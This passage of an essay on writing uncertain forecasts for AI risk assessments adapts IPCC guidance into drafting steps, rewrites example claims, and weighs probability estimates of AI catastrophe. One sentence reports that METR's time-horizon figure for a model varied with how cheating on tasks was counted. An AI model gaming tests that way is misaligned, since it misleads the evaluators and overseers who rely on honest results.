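| A full set of probabilities | A graph or a list of percentiles |

Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower total employment, so employment forecasts belong in the first row. METR's measurements of task length support a range, but not yet a probability for that range, so forecasts based on them belong in a different row.

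The guidance also calls for a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter explaining how the authors got from the evidence to their judgment. To reduce overconfidence, it suggests that authors each write down an estimate before the group discussion, since groups tend to converge on one view and then trust it too much. It also encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, which governments often need to prepare for but assessors worried about their credibility may be tempted to leave out.

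IPCC authors have not followed the guidance consistently. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts working on IPCC reports in 2018. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 53% of the social scientists and 50% of the engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the true difference may be smaller. Some social scientists objected that the terms did not suit research on human choices.

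The experts also gave the numerical range they thought each likelihood term conveyed. For "likely" with high confidence, only half of the ranges fell within the official 66–100%. With medium confidence, 18% did. These experts had written such terms for the IPCC, so policymakers can hardly be expected to know the scale by heart. Kause and colleagues misstate it twice, giving 0–10% for "exceptionally unlikely" and 66–100% for "very likely". This is another reason to print the numbers beside the words.

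Interviews with people who wrote two IPCC reports from 2019 suggest that the drafting process matters as well as the wording rules. Some added the uncertainty terms at the very end, under time pressure. They also kept most low-confidence findings out of the summaries, because space was short and governments asked why they should read about things the scientists did not know. An AI assessment that left out such findings would contain little about some of its most important subjects.

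### Seven steps for drafting a forecast

No assessment body has adopted these steps as a set. They combine the advice to the IPCC with remedies for the failures in forecasts about glaciers, AI timelines and jobs.

1. Trace the claim to its first source and read that source. Two reports that both rely on a third count as one piece of evidence. If the trail ends in an interview or a newspaper article, say so or leave the claim out.

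2. Name the event and write the resolution criteria, including who will measure the outcome and what happens if the measurement changes. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating. Someone who had forecast a "time horizon of 100 hours" could have been right or wrong on the same test results.

3. Give a range of dates with probabilities. For an invented event, "a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 90% by 2045" tells a government how soon it might have to be ready and how long it might have to wait. Numbers are also clearer than words, and in experiments they sometimes preserved more trust after a miss. If nobody has made a credible estimate, report the strength of the evidence and don't make up a number.

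4. State the condition and say separately how likely it is to hold. Suppose that a condition has a 60% chance of holding and that the event has an 80% chance of following if it does. The overall probability of the event is then at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. It could be as high as 88%, if the event is certain to happen when the condition fails. A reader who sees only "80%" could be badly misled.

5. Say whose forecast it is, when they made it and whether they have a stake in it. Also say whether the assessors agree with it. The IPCC's explanation that it did not own its most extreme emissions scenario would have been more useful beside the original projections than years afterwards.

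6. Say in advance what a miss would and would not imply. The same explanation sounds like an excuse if it first appears after the miss. It should name at least one result that would make the authors change their minds, because otherwise it is only a disclaimer.

7. Set a date for review, and name any event that would bring it forward, such as a new laboratory trial. In a fast-moving field, the authors should expect to publish some corrections before the next edition.

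### Deleting the claim

Authors can test how much a report depends on a forecast by deleting it and rereading the main conclusions. All of the IPCC's main conclusions stood without the glacier date. A forecast like that adds risk and contributes little, so authors should keep it only if readers need the forecast itself.

If a conclusion does fall when the claim goes, the authors should look for other evidence or make the conclusion conditional. Suppose three pieces of evidence each have an 80% chance of being sound, independently of one another. A conclusion that requires all three has a

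0.8³ ≈ 51%

chance of keeping its support. If any one of them would be enough, the chance is 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99%.

A conclusion may survive the deletion of any one AI forecast because the remaining forecasts share its assumption about the pace of progress. Authors should therefore also test the conclusion without that assumption. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the findings of Bengio and colleagues about fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery would stand, because people already use AI for all of these, but most of what they say about 2030 would not. Authors could also assume progress twice as fast as expected, to see which conclusions are too reassuring.

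### Four sentences rewritten

The rewrites in this group are illustrations, and no assessment body has adopted them. They contain no new probabilities.

The IPCC's original glacier sentence gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the retreat and the warming continued at the same rates. Authors who had traced the date could have written:

> Himalayan glaciers are retreating, but we have found no study that supports a date for their disappearance. The year 2035 appears in magazine articles and in a WWF report, none of which can be traced to published research. In 1996 V. M. Kotlyakov forecast that the total area of all glaciers outside the polar regions, not just those in the Himalaya, would fall by about 80% by 2350.

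Tracing the source leaves no prediction to assign a probability to. An editor would probably have cut the last three sentences, which would have been fine because no main conclusion depended on them.

The biological claim "AI enables novices to make biological weapons" needs more repair:

> AI models help novices answer questions about biology much more accurately. We are uncertain how far this carries over to laboratory work. In a trial in mid-2025, 4 of 77 novices with AI and 5 of 76 with only the internet completed the core tasks in a harmless substitute for making a virus. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models. If far more succeed, we will have understated the present risk and will revise this finding at once. Another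 low result would not show that AI is useless to trained biologists.

The original trial supplies the resolution criteria. The rewrite gives no probability of an attack, for which the evidence is much weaker. If the whole paragraph were deleted, the case for safeguards would be weaker but would still hold, since it rests partly on how many people an attack could kill.

For task length, the UN panel predicted that if recent improvement continued, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. A version with a deadline might read:

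> METR estimates that an AI model released in November 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take skilled people about five hours. If this length doubles every four to seven months, it will reach roughly 45 to 340 hours by November 2027. This is our extrapolation, and we have not estimated how likely the trend is to continue. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so checking the forecast will require longer tasks. A result outside the range would mean the pace had changed, and we would review every finding that depends on it.

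The lower end of the range allows for METR's correction of its earlier estimates. Readers can also work out the doubling time that a miss would imply. A result of 30 hours would mean about 2.5 doublings in 24 months, or one every ten months, while 700 hours would mean seven doublings, or one every three and a half months.

But the rewrite also exposes a weakness in the original. The conditional forecast can hardly fail, because it follows arithmetically from the starting length and the doubling time. All the uncertainty is in whether the trend will continue, which is left as an unknown in the rewrite. To be more useful to a planner, assessors would have to ask forecasters for the probability that the trend will continue and publish the answer.

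The original job-loss forecast was that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. An assessment could report it this way:

> In May 2025 Dario Amodei, whose company sells AI models, said that AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave no probability, and we do not adopt his figure. The rate was 4.3% in January 2026. The clearest sign of an effect so far is among people aged 22 to 25, whose employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 19% behind that of their peers. If unemployment stays below 10% until the end of May 2030, the forecast will not have come true, but AI may still have made it harder for young people to start a career. If unemployment passes 10%, economists will need to find out how much of the rise AI caused. We will review both measures every year.

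This wording leaves out the figure of half of entry-level jobs, because no official statistic counts such jobs. The summary could leave out Amodei's forecast entirely, since none of the evidence about young workers depends on it. A reason to keep it is that ministers will have heard the figure and will want to know what to make of it. If the summary has room for only one sentence, it should be about young workers.

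### How conditions get lost

Most of these rewrites are several times as long as the sentences they replace, so newspapers will leave out some of the qualifications. The IPCC worded its range of 2030 to 2052 carefully, but journalists and politicians still reduced it to "12 years".

People also increasingly read summaries written by AI. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, removed the confidence labels from 300 IPCC statements and asked language models to guess them. The best model, GPT-4, was right 47% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four labels. All three models tended to overstate the confidence of statements that the IPCC had marked low or medium. Today's models may well do better, but three non-experts got only 36% right on the same task. This suggests, on very little data, that the wording gives few clues to how sure the scientists were.

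Authors can put the uncertainty in the main clause. "Evidence that AI helps novices in the laboratory is weak" is harder to distort than "AI helps novices in the laboratory (low confidence)", because an editor shortening the second sentence will cut the brackets first. Authors can also write their own short version of a forecast. For task length, it might read, "On recent trends, AI by late 2027 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people between a week and two months." A careless reporter could still drop "on recent trends", but the authors could point to the published sentence when asking for a correction.

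A forecast also needs someone ready to answer questions about it. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council criticised the IPCC's slow response to reports of errors and recommended a communications plan with rules on who could speak for the panel. Such a plan could have helped the panel answer the "12 years" claim in 2019.

Readers also treat scenarios as predictions, even when told otherwise. Giving several scenarios helps, but the OECD's four futures for AI have no probabilities attached, so readers could easily assume that each has a one-in-four chance, or that the authors expect one of the middle two. If assessors think one scenario is much less likely than the others, they should say so beside it.

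### Whether to give probabilities for an AI catastrophe

Some researchers think that putting a probability on the gravest risks does more harm than good. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. They call such numbers "pseudo-quantification", meaning speculation that looks like measurement. They accept that concrete evidence may come too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to some risks, such as alien invasion. Both contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

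The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why past data are of little help. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Extrapolating from those deaths would probably put the chance of extinction very low, but the concern is about future systems, not present ones.

A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't solve this problem. To find out whether events she puts at 0.1% really happen 1% of the time, somebody would need a great many of them. With 300 independent events, the chance that none occurs is

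0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74% if she is right, and 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% if the true rate is 1%.

Even 300 forecasts would therefore give only fairly good evidence, and hardly anyone has made that many about rare disasters. Being well calibrated on elections and test scores is only weak evidence that someone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

Forecasters reply that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. A ministry that declines to pay for the £10 million scheme is acting as if the probability were below 20%. Other people can challenge a written estimate and, over time, see whose estimates were accurate on questions that resolve sooner. Forecasters add that numbers can accompany scenarios and descriptions without replacing them.

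Narayanan and Kapoor instead suggest that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. That is good advice for light measures, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. It helps less with burdensome ones, which might be clearly worthwhile if the risk were 10% and clearly wasteful if it were 0.01%. One reader of the essay also objected that if the estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary.

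Forecasters can express uncertainty without choosing a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers use additional tools of this kind, though he accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) One established method, the theory of belief functions, lets an expert leave part of her judgment uncommitted. If asked whether an untested machine will break down in its first year, she might assign 10% to evidence that it will, 40% to evidence that it won't, and 50% to neither. The probability of a breakdown is then between 10% and 60%. If the owner should buy a spare whenever the probability exceeds 20%, he can see from this range that the evidence doesn't settle whether to buy one, which a single figure of 35% would have hidden.

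Risk modellers break a disaster into steps in the hope of making their estimates better founded. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this for reactor accidents in a 1975 study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two proposals for doing the same for AI. In one, modellers describe a path from an AI capability to a harm and estimate the path's probability and severity. In the other, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which new evidence about one cause changes the estimates for the others.

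Either could make a missed forecast easier to learn from, because it would show which step was wrong, much as climate scientists could tell errors in their models from errors in assumed emissions. But dividing a guess into smaller guesses can also multiply the errors. Suppose a harm requires five steps in succession. If one expert gives each step a 30% chance once the previous one has happened, and another gives each step 50%, their overall estimates are 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% and 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1%, a thirteenfold difference that results from a fairly ordinary disagreement about each step.

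Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are immature. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but general-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but researchers have not agreed what that is. One method the paper describes gives bands of risk and records the assumptions behind them. This seems a sensible form for an assessment until someone has tested the models against events.

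For now, the case for printing probabilities is strongest for forecasts that people can check within a few years, such as the result of a repeated laboratory trial. The IPCC's rule on high confidence would keep any single figure for human extinction out of a report. Leaving out extinction altogether would be a mistake, since ministers will see the estimates elsewhere. Assessors could report how far published estimates differ, who made them and why nobody can yet tell which are better, without endorsing an average.

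### Publishing the scores

Assessors who give probabilities can also publish how well they did. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Someone who forecasts 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Suppose an assessment makes five forecasts at 80% and four come true. Its average is

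(4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.16,

which is better than guessing, even though one forecast missed. A critic can still quote the miss, but the authors can reply with the whole record, including the forecasts that nobody remembers because they came true.

The published record could also help critics, who would no longer have to search for mistakes. A bad first year might do lasting harm to a new institution, and with only five forecasts, luck would have a large effect on the score. Two misses instead of one would raise the average score to 0.28, worse than always saying 50%. Assessors would have to explain this before the results came in, because hardly anyone would believe them afterwards.

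The AI Futures Project let others recalculate its grading of *AI 2027*, but it graded the predictions itself and decided how to average them only after the events. An assessment body could avoid both weaknesses by fixing the scoring rule when it publishes the forecasts and asking an outside group to apply it. The scoring would also have to cover every forecast in the report, because readers might suspect that a selection made later left out the embarrassing ones.
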